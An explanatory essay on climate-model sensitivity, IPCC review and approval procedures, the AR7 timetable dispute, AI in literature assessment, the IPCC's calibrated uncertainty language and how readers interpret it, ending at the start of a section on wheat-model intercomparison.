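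Hausfather and colleagues prefer to report results by warming level where the question allows it, and to use a selected set of models where dates matter. This seems right as a default, but there are two good reasons not to delete the other models.

The first reason to keep the hot models is the risk of extreme warming. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied to the comment in a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. *Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6*, from the British modelling project UKESM, also treats sensitivities above 5 °C as very unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. About 18% of CMIP6 models have such a sensitivity, while the IPCC's range implies a probability of roughly 5%. Weighting all models equally therefore gives this outcome far too much weight, while selecting models by climate sensitivity gives it none. Selecting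 by transient response can leave some of these models in, but removes those that warm fastest as CO2 rises. If a sensitivity this high would cause ten times the damage of the expected one, a 5% chance of it would account for about a third of the average damage, and a study that dropped every such model would miss all of that third.

Hausfather and colleagues accept this point and suggest using the high-sensitivity models separately to examine extreme risks. Forster and colleagues also value them for this, because a full model simulates how heat, rain and wind would change together in a very warm world. A planner can test a design against such a simulation without treating it as the most probable future.

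The other reason is that a model that gets global warming wrong may still be the best one for a particular region or process. Hausfather and colleagues mention drought in south-western North America, where projections differ widely for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity. Selecting models by global temperature also leaves regional errors in place. *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations* (Kornhuber, 2024) found that extreme heat in some regions has grown faster than models simulate, although the models predicted the global average well.

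### The case against low sensitivity

More recent evidence has put pressure on the models at the other end of the range. The planet's energy imbalance has grown faster than models predicted, and this could mean that the Earth loses less extra heat per degree than many of them assume. The relation $N = F + \lambda\,\Delta T$ shows why. Take a forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre and warming of 1.2 °C since the 19th century, in round numbers:

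| Forcing, $F$ | Energy imbalance, $N$ | Implied $\lambda$ | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.8 | −1.58 | 2.5 °C |
| 2.7 | 1.1 | −1.33 | 3.0 °C |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | −1.58 | 2.5 °C |

A larger imbalance raises the implied sensitivity if the forcing is unchanged. In the last row, the forcing has also risen, and the implied sensitivity returns to its original value. The forcing could have risen in reality, because cleaner air contains fewer aerosols to reflect sunlight.

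Gunnar Myhre and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the satellite trend. The 2026 analysis by Gyuleva and colleagues also pointed to higher estimates. James Hansen and colleagues went further in 2025 and put climate sensitivity at about 4.5 °C. They think aerosols have hidden more past warming than the IPCC assumed, and that the planet is now warming faster as the air gets cleaner.

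The evidence against very low climate sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for very high sensitivity. The satellite record covers only about 25 years, and scientists have not established how much of the trend comes from aerosols, clouds responding to warming or natural variability. Hansen's combination of strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity must also match the timing of past warming, which several CMIP6 models with that combination got wrong. Adding the temperatures of the early 2020s has so far raised estimates of the transient response only slightly.

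It is too early to tell whether CMIP7 will have as many high-sensitivity models as CMIP6. Its first users will have to decide whether to select models by the IPCC's 2021 limits, which predate the recent evidence on the energy imbalance, or wait for the next assessment.

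## Organising expert assessment, review and government approval

Governments accept the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity partly because they helped produce the report that contains it. The IPCC recruits scientists to assess published research, sends their drafts out for review, and asks its 195 member governments to agree on a summary. It does no research of its own and runs no climate models. Each assessment cycle produces three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. The sixth cycle (AR6) ran from 2015 to 2023, and the seventh (AR7) is under way.

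For AR6's physical science report, 234 authors from 66 countries assessed more than 14,000 studies and received 78,007 review comments, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*.

### Choosing the questions and the authors

A meeting of experts first proposes a chapter-by-chapter outline, which governments then amend and agree on. This limits the authors to questions that governments want answered, and makes it harder for a government to object later that nobody requested a chapter. It also gives governments an early chance to keep awkward subjects out. *Politics of approval*, a study of how the IPCC writes its reports, finds that governments try to shape the text from the election of the IPCC's leading scientists onwards, although their efforts are most visible in the final session. The AR7 outlines were on the agenda in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. That session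 ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

Governments and observer organisations next nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected scientists choose among them. They look for a mix of disciplines and regions, so that no single country or school of thought controls a chapter. According to IPCC figures, 41% of the experts selected for the 2021 report came from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, 28% were women, and 63% were new to the process.

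Authors are volunteers, so scientists whose employers can't spare them will probably not apply. Chapters on climate models need people who know the models well, and many of those people build them. They may end up assessing their own work or that of close colleagues. Other authors can challenge them, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### Three rounds of comments

The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. Anyone with relevant knowledge can register. Both experts and governments comment on the second draft, and governments alone comment on the final draft of the summary. An IPCC infographic gives the numbers for the 2021 report:

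| Draft | Who comments | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the report | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with a draft summary | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments | 3,158 |

In all, 1,891 experts and 47 governments took part. The corresponding 2013 report received 54,677 comments from 1,089 experts, according to the IPCC's *Working Group I Fact Sheet* (2014).

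Authors must answer every comment in writing. If the 78,007 comments were shared equally, each author would have about 333 to answer, on top of the drafting. The rule guards against authors ignoring an inconvenient objection, but an overworked author can satisfy it with a brief reply that doesn't address the point. *IPCC Process* explains that the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies along with the report. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the authors had a good reason to reject an objection.

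The IPCC also gives each chapter two to four review editors, who take no part in the drafting. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, says their job is to ensure that authors properly consider all substantive comments and that the text reflects real controversies.

These safeguards failed in the 2007 report on impacts, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept it and the review editors did not get it corrected. After an outside review of its procedures in 2010, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on review and approval, and now has a formal protocol for handling possible errors.

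Reviewers check whether the text fairly reflects published research, but they don't rerun the climate models or inspect the code. If every published study relies on models that get the tropical Pacific wrong, reviewers can ask the authors to say so, but they can't supply results from more accurate models.

### Approving the summary line by line

The IPCC (2018) distinguishes approval from acceptance in its procedures. Governments approve the summary for policymakers by discussing and agreeing on every line. They accept the chapters as a comprehensive and balanced account, without debating the wording.

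At the approval session, the chair puts each sentence on a screen. Delegates propose changes, and the authors explain whether the chapters support them. Small groups work on disputed passages and bring new wording back to the full session. A sentence passes when no government objects any longer. This takes days, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each of 195 governments independently objected to just one sentence in 100, only about 14% of the sentences would pass without an objection. (In practice far fewer governments speak, and they tend to object to the same passages.)

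Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, but they can't keep a sentence that a government refuses to approve. The procedure is therefore better at preventing false statements than at preventing omissions.

At a session in Madrid in 1995, for example, governments disputed one adjective in a sentence on whether people were already changing the climate. The draft said the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted weaker language, and after trying many alternatives the session settled on "discernible".

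The new word, adopted under political pressure, was weaker, since "appreciable" suggests an influence large enough to matter and "discernible" only one that scientists can detect. But it arguably fitted the evidence better, which made the sentence easier for scientists to defend. The main new studies compared the observed pattern of warming with the pattern that models produced when greenhouse gases and aerosols increased. A match too close to be chance shows that the influence exists, but not how large it is.

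After such a session, the authors adjust the chapters wherever the approved summary requires it. When they did so in 1995, opponents accused one chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, of secretly altering the science. The suspicion is understandable, because readers can't tell from the final chapter alone whether a revision corrected an inconsistency or gave in to a government. Publishing the earlier drafts helps them judge.

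### What governments add and delete

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic study of these changes. The researchers found that government review and approval lengthened recent summaries by 17 to 53%. In one summary they followed through every stage, its authors had made most of the changes before the approval session began, mainly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. The session added examples, policy relevance and more nuanced expert judgement. Readers can check the word counts, but several of the researchers were not neutral because they had helped to run the IPCC's work on impacts.

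Summaries shrank when governments could not agree on politically sensitive subjects. The best-known case is the 2014 report on cutting emissions. Its draft summary had figures showing how much of the growth in emissions came from countries in each income group. Some developing countries feared that negotiators would use these groups to assign new obligations, and governments removed the figures at the Berlin session. The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had also deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject, cutting anything that made even one of them uncomfortable.

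The deleted material stayed in the full report, so the scientific assessment remained intact. But governments had changed what most politicians and journalists would read, which can matter just as much. The deletions also concerned who should act and pay, where the choice of categories directly affects negotiations. There is less evidence of similar damage to the physical science summaries.

Influence depends partly on who can attend. A large delegation can send people to several small groups at once, while a single delegate has to choose one. When a session runs over, delegates who can't change their flights miss the final decisions. Online meetings avoid the travel, but more than 30 African countries warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections before the IPCC's online session in December 2026. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting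 that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part.

### Does consensus make the reports too cautious?

Critics argue that a text everyone must agree on will understate the risks. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) trace the problem to scientists as well as governments. Scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they tend to err "on the side of least drama".

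Sea level is their strongest case. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because there was no agreement on how to model it. The next report included an estimate for ice flow and projected 26 to 82 cm for a similar period. The 2007 report noted the omission, but an engineer who used only its range would have built too low. Governments were not responsible for the omission, so abolishing line-by-line approval would not have prevented it.

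The charge of systematic caution fits global temperature less well, since the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested were too high about as often as too low. Consensus also didn't prevent strong language in 2021, when governments approved a sentence calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

Defenders of approval say it commits governments to the findings. A government that has agreed to every line can't easily dispute the summary a few months later. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), observe that countries usually don't question the approved view in the UN climate negotiations, which also work by consensus. A report by scientists alone would lack this benefit, which matters most to negotiators. Someone designing a sea wall gains little from knowing that 195 governments accept a sentence,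 and should read the chapters for the outcomes the summary treats as unlikely.

### The dispute over AR7

The IPCC also sets its timetable by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a report before it is finished. AR7 began in July 2023. As Keating (2026) recounts in a *Q&A* for Carbon Brief, governments agreed in January 2024 to publish its final synthesis in 2029, but they have not agreed on dates for the three main reports. Talks failed in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. A sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa, ended on 16 October 2026 when the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

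The main disagreement is about the global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that takes place every five years. The next one ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028 and should inform the following round of national targets. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables that remained when the Addis Ababa talks stopped:

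| Timetable | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in 2028, starting in May | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| All in 2028, starting in April | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| Last report in early 2029 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Last two reports in 2029 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028 so that the stocktake can draw on current science about impacts and emissions cuts as well as warming (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). If the reports come later, countries may plan their next steps without an agreed view on how far some warming can be reversed (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*).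 A long delay could also cause the IPCC to lose some of its authors and leave the reports relying on older studies.

Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted the faster schedule. India argues that developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change in general, not to serve one negotiating process. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions. Russia wants more time for authors and reviewers, and considers the risk of losing authors minimal.

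The complaint about workload has some merit. Under the fastest timetables, a small ministry would have to handle three reports of thousands of pages within about six months. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* already require organisers to avoid overlapping government reviews where they can. But the least developed countries and small island states, which have some of the smallest ministries, as groups want the reports sooner. This weakens the claim that a slower schedule would serve developing countries in general.

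Even the faster timetables in the table would deliver only the physical science report before June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends. The other two reports could still influence the political decisions at COP33, but they would come too late for the experts. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed publishing all three between February and April 2028. That would have met the June date but left very little time for the authors, who were chosen only in August 2025.

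The dispute spread to the budget when some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. In an open letter, authors working on the reports warned about money and deadlines (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Without an approved budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have paid for staff work and author meetings, even with money it already had.

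Governments resumed the session online in the first days of December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. The IPCC announced that it could now continue work on all its planned AR7 reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", since the work would continue under very difficult conditions. The budget is only partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise".

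Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, Skea had said in April 2026 that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have largely got one without persuading the others. The deadline for CMIP7 results is also still undecided.

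### More studies than the authors can read

Authors would struggle to keep up with the amount of research under any of these timetables. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, cited a number of studies equal to about 60% of the climate research in one large database, while AR6 cited about 15% (Al Khourdajie, 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*). Part of the decline may come from careful selection, since authors don't need to cite weak or repetitive papers, but they may also miss important ones. A Carbon Brief guest post estimates that only 11 of the roughly 13,500 references in the 2021 report were in a language other than English.

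Al Khourdajie proposes using machine learning to search and sort the literature. Experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns to classify the rest. The experts then check how it classifies papers it was not trained on, and can keep correcting it as they read. Other programs group papers by topic or map who cites whom, which can reveal subjects that few people have studied.

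Suppose a search finds 100,000 papers, of which 10,000 are relevant. A program that selects 95% of the relevant papers and 5% of the others leaves the authors with 14,000 to read, but it also discards 500 relevant papers. Losing these matters more than losing a random sample would, because they probably have unusual vocabulary or methods, and perhaps come from regions that the experts' sample barely covered. The authors should therefore also read some of the rejected papers.

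Having AI weigh the evidence and draft the text is more contentious. Al Khourdajie objected in 2025 that the available tools could not judge the quality of a study or reconcile conflicting findings. AI models have become much more capable since then, so this objection may not last. Buck and colleagues warn that a language model can also invent plausible facts, give different answers to the same question, and blur the IPCC's careful wording about confidence. Linking each answer to a passage in the source makes checking easier, but the answer can still misrepresent the passage.

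Their deeper concern is that a good AI summary could replace the discussions in which hundreds of researchers work out a shared view. Governments treat the result as settled largely because of those discussions and the approval session that follows. This is a good argument for leaving the judgement to people, but not against using AI to find papers.

Refusing AI altogether also has drawbacks. An earlier version of the analysis, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), warns that some people may see strict limits as a way for rich countries to keep control, because translation and writing tools could help authors who don't work in English. Outsiders will use AI whatever the IPCC decides. A campaign group could use a model to write a rival "shadow" report from the same literature, slanted to suit its aims, and then accuse the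 IPCC of ignoring a superior analysis. Governments could also use AI to compare the summary with the chapters during approval, which might expose unjustified deletions or give delegates many more reasons to object.

Al Khourdajie sees two possible roles for the IPCC. It could build its own AI tools, which would give it control over the methods but require money and technical staff. Or it could assess AI-based reviews that others have published, as it does other research. The second role is closer to the IPCC's existing mandate and easier to afford on a partial budget, but IPCC authors would have to judge tools whose training and errors they might not be able to inspect. A comprehensive policy on AI would in any case need the agreement of all member governments.

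## Stating uncertainty in words that readers understand

The sentences that governments approve in an IPCC summary often contain terms with fixed definitions, such as "very likely" or "medium confidence". The IPCC calls this calibrated language. It helps hundreds of authors use the same word for the same degree of certainty, but readers who don't know the definitions can easily misjudge a finding. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

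### The two scales

The likelihood scale translates words into probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
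| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms' ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Where the evidence allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of a term.

The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, so two teams may assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

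Confidence differs from probability, and two estimates can give the same probability but deserve different confidence. A gambler might put the chance of heads at 50% both for a coin that has come up heads in half of 1,000 tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Ten new tosses of each coin could change the estimate a great deal only for the bent one. The guidance lets authors use "about as likely as not" for the first coin but not for the second, because they should not use the term to express ignorance.

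### Choosing the words for one finding

What authors know about a quantity determines which scale they should use:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | Only the ratings for evidence and agreement |
| The direction of change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The rough size | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
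| The probability of an event or range | Likelihood, provided that confidence is at least high |
| The full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, on the same condition |

Take the IPCC's 2021 projection for its middle scenario, 1.8 °C of warming by 2081–2100 with a "very likely" range of 1.2 to 2.6 °C. The guidance would lead the authors of such a finding through these steps:

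1. They define the quantity. Global temperature over stated years is precise enough to have a probability. The finding is conditional on the scenario, so they need not judge whether emissions will follow it.
2. Each author writes down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident.
3. They rate the evidence. Here they have both adjusted CMIP6 projections and a simple climate model, which they could reasonably call robust evidence with high agreement.
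4. They choose the scale. They have a numerical range, so they should state its likelihood.
5. They consider what the range leaves out, especially errors that all the models share. If they still think the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome, they call it "very likely".
6. They decide whether to mention confidence. They can leave it out if it is high or very high.
7. They explain their reasons in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

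### Why 90% of the models can mean only "likely"

The fifth step can lower a rating considerably. In its 2013 report, the IPCC rated the range that contained 90% of the CMIP5 models' projections of global temperature as only "likely". The rating expresses the chance that the Earth's actual temperature will fall within that range, which can be lower than the share of model projections that do.

Suppose that the models' projections have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. A range of 0.66 °C either side of their average then contains 90% of them. If all the models also share an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, the total uncertainty is

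$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2} = 0.57\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

and the same range has only about a 76% chance of containing the real outcome, which makes it "likely". The shared error would have to be about 1.4 times as large as the spread before the chance fell to 66%.

Nobody can measure the shared error directly, so authors have to judge its size. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, which is a good reason to choose the weaker term. The 2021 authors used "very likely" for a range they built from several kinds of evidence instead of from the models' raw spread.

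### What readers take the terms to mean

The psychologist David Budescu has led most of the research on how the public reads these terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

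| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, words only in the text | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual interpretations varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. Without numbers in the text, 64% ranked at least some of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% when the text included numbers. The table of definitions helped only slightly. Among those who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

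Budescu and colleagues changed four sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives, such as "unlikely" followed by "will not". These may have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term.

The volunteers in that study came from one university, but the team got similar results in 2012 from a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the team's later and much larger study, published in 2014, in which almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight IPCC sentences in 17 languages. The design was split evenly between the IPCC's practice, with words in the text and a separate table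 of definitions, and a format that added the numbers to each sentence.

In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones reports averages of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* says that 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they saw the numbers. Seeing the numbers also made readings more similar across languages. This could matter a great deal for some languages, since *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did.

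The averages probably exaggerate how much readers misunderstand the terms. If 60% of people read "very likely" as 90% and the rest answer at random, the average is 74%, although hardly anyone thinks the term means that. The medians in the 2009 study are less sensitive to careless answers, and for "very likely" the median was nearly right. But random answers can't easily explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely".

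### Change the definitions or print the numbers?

The IPCC could also redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new boundaries from the way Americans in the international study used the words outside any climate context. Under these boundaries, "very likely" began at 65 or 75%, depending on the statistical method. They checked the new definitions against the answers of British and Australian readers, and 40 to 50% of the answers fitted them, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's definitions.

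Part of this improvement is automatic, because wider categories include more answers. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 percentage points, and the new one covers 25 or 35. A planner would also lose information if the same term described a 76% chance and a 97% chance. Printing the numbers achieved a similar improvement in the international study without losing that information, so it seems the better remedy. Budescu recommends both, and would also let authors narrow the range where they can, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)".

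The IPCC's authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 study. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated the chapter on risk and uncertainty, wanted the IPCC to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change, because delegates from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the terms. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the delegates understood the terms, since people who misread a term usually don't know it. Delegates can also question the authors during the approval session, which other readers cannot do.

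### The trouble with "unlikely"

Readers can get the probability right and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a 2025 paper, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, reported eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took both to mean a chance of about 20%, but they reacted very differently:

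| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the term to a sea-level rise that no model had projected | 60% | 11% |

Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone, so readers sense a dispute. This could be harmful when the IPCC describes a disaster with a 20% chance as "unlikely", because readers may conclude that only a few scientists take it seriously. In an earlier study that used a computer game, players were less willing to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability".

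The results on perceived consensus are harder to interpret because the question was ambiguous. In another experiment, the researchers asked people how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a forecast. Someone who reads that 3 °C of warming is unlikely could take the question to mean agreement that it is unlikely, or agreement that it will happen. In the experiment that used forecasts attributed to the IPCC, the wording had no measurable effect on how concerned people were.

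The IPCC mostly avoids "unlikely" by describing the probable outcome instead. Juanchich and colleagues counted 26 uses of "likely" in AR6 for each use of "unlikely". Readers saw more consensus behind "likely less than 2 °C" than behind "unlikely to be more than 2 °C". However, saying that warming would "likely not" reach a level worked no better than "unlikely". A "10–33% probability" worked as well as "a small probability".

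### How consistently authors use the scales

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2018 for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only about 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the 81% figure is uncertain. The difference is still plausible, because it is easier to attach a probability to a temperature than to the success of a policy.

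IPCC authors also disagree about what the scales mean. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood studied three special reports that the IPCC published after AR5. According to Kause and colleagues, his interviews showed that some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a judgement about how good a probability estimate is. In the survey, authors gave wider probability ranges for a "likely" finding with medium confidence than for one with high confidence. Their ranges only partly matched the official definitions.

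The obvious way to test whether ratings are reproducible is to have a second team rate the same evidence, but researchers have instead tried a cheaper test with language models. For *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 sentences with confidence ratings from the three main AR6 reports. They hid the ratings for 300 sentences and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". ("Very low" was almost absent from the reports.) They repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

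| Who or what guessed the ratings | Published | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three people without climate expertise | 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4, shown four examples | 2023 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 2025 | 89% |
| A small language model trained on the other 7,794 sentences | 2025 | 54% |

Most models were overconfident, especially about findings that the IPCC had rated low or medium confidence. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42% without reasoning, 45% with a little, and 36% with a moderate amount, compared with 25% for random guessing.

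Lacombe and colleagues attribute the jump with web search to better access to evidence. But the IPCC's reports are online and include the ratings, so the model may have found the answers there. The scores without search are also hard to interpret, because a model can do fairly well from the wording alone. One OpenAI model wrote a short program that chose ratings from keywords, such as "high" for sentences containing "very likely", and got 41% right.

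AI models have improved a great deal since these tests, so newer ones may well score higher. But if they had memorised the reports, a high score would not show that the ratings were reproducible. A better test would use findings whose ratings the IPCC has not yet published, and would also include climate scientists, since nobody knows how well they would score.

### Whether the IPCC needs both scales

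One objection to having two scales is that authors can express doubts about a model or method in either one. In 2013, authors lowered the likelihood of the CMIP5 range from 90% to "likely" to allow for errors the models might share. In other findings, authors keep the likelihood term and add "medium confidence", as they did in 2021 for the 5 °C upper limit on climate sensitivity. Readers can't always tell whether the probability already allows for the authors' doubts or should be lowered further.

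Confidence ratings also cannbe scored by how often the statements turn out to be true. If only half of all "likely" statements came true, the IPCC would have used the term wrongly. No failure rate could show that it had misused "medium confidence", because that term is not defined by a frequency.

The main argument for keeping both scales is that many findings don't support a probability. Authors may know that a policy tends to reduce emissions but have only a few dissimilar studies of it. Any probability they gave would be falsely precise, but without some rating, readers couldn't distinguish the finding from a well-established one. This justifies a confidence scale for findings without probabilities, but not using both scales in one sentence.

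Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and to explain why they include such findings. This limits speculation in the reports, but it gives authors an easy reason to leave out a poorly understood danger, much as the 2007 report left faster ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level range. The guidance also asks authors to cover severe, improbable outcomes, so they have to decide which instruction matters more. Kause and colleagues cite research showing that IPCC authors have used high confidence levels more often since 1990. The increase could reflect better science or a habit of omitting low-confidence findings.

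Little evidence also exists on how the public understands "low confidence", because the main experiments tested likelihood terms. A reader could easily take it to mean "probably false", when it means that the evidence is limited or conflicting.

The 2010 guidance was a revision made partly in response to the first Budescu experiment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. The guidance encouraged numbers but did not require them beside every term. The IPCC appointed AR7's 664 authors in August 2025 but appears not to have adopted new guidance for the report. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing confidence ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the studies on a question by a stated method. Its co-authors include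 Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. The proposed method would make it easier to see how authors reached a rating, but it would not establish how often "medium confidence" findings prove correct.

### Do "likely" findings come true?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check the IPCC's calibration, researchers would collect its old "likely" findings, work out which ones later evidence had settled, and count how many were right. Nobody seems to have done this systematically. Hausfather and colleagues' comparison of old projections with later warming comes closest, but it tested how much warming was projected, not the IPCC's probability terms.

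Many "likely" findings concern the end of the century, so they cannot be checked yet. Others concern the distant past, where new studies may change the estimate without settling it. The remaining findings could be too few to show whether "likely" findings are right as often as stated. Even if "likely" findings are right 66% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain ten or fewer correct findings about 10% of the time by chance. The real uncertainty is greater because the findings are not independent. If the models respond too strongly to CO2, for example, projections of heat, sea ice and sea level could all be wrong.

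Defining "likely" as 66 to 100% also makes it impossible to detect too much caution. If 98% of "likely" findings turned out to be right, they would fit the definition, although a stronger term would have been more informative. Narrower ranges, as Budescu recommends, would make the findings easier to check and understand. Ho and colleagues cite research on 1,514 intelligence forecasts with numerical probabilities, and a similar archive of climate findings would be a good start.

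Looking only at famous findings would be misleading. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most of the recent warming, then raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. But if authors often use "likely" for chances near 66%, a good number of other "likely" findings should have turned out to be wrong. A fair check would have to include those, even if later reports quietly dropped them.

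## Comparing crop, water, impact and energy-economy models

Farmers harvest wheat every year, so crop modellers have regular outcomes to test their models against, which climate scientists lack. Even so, most studies of how climate change would affect harvests used a single crop model until the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP) brought modelling groups together. Researchers also compare models of rivers, heat deaths and energy use, and the results depend heavily on what they can test.

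### Wheat models in today's fields and in a hotter climate

A crop model simulates a field through the growing season. It calculates how fast the plants develop, how much light they capture and how much soil water is available to them, and gives the yield at the end. *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change* (Asseng et al., 2013) reports AgMIP's first large comparison, of 27 wheat models at sites in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. The modellers first simulated the yields blind, without knowing the measured values. They then received the measured yields and growth records and calibrated their models.

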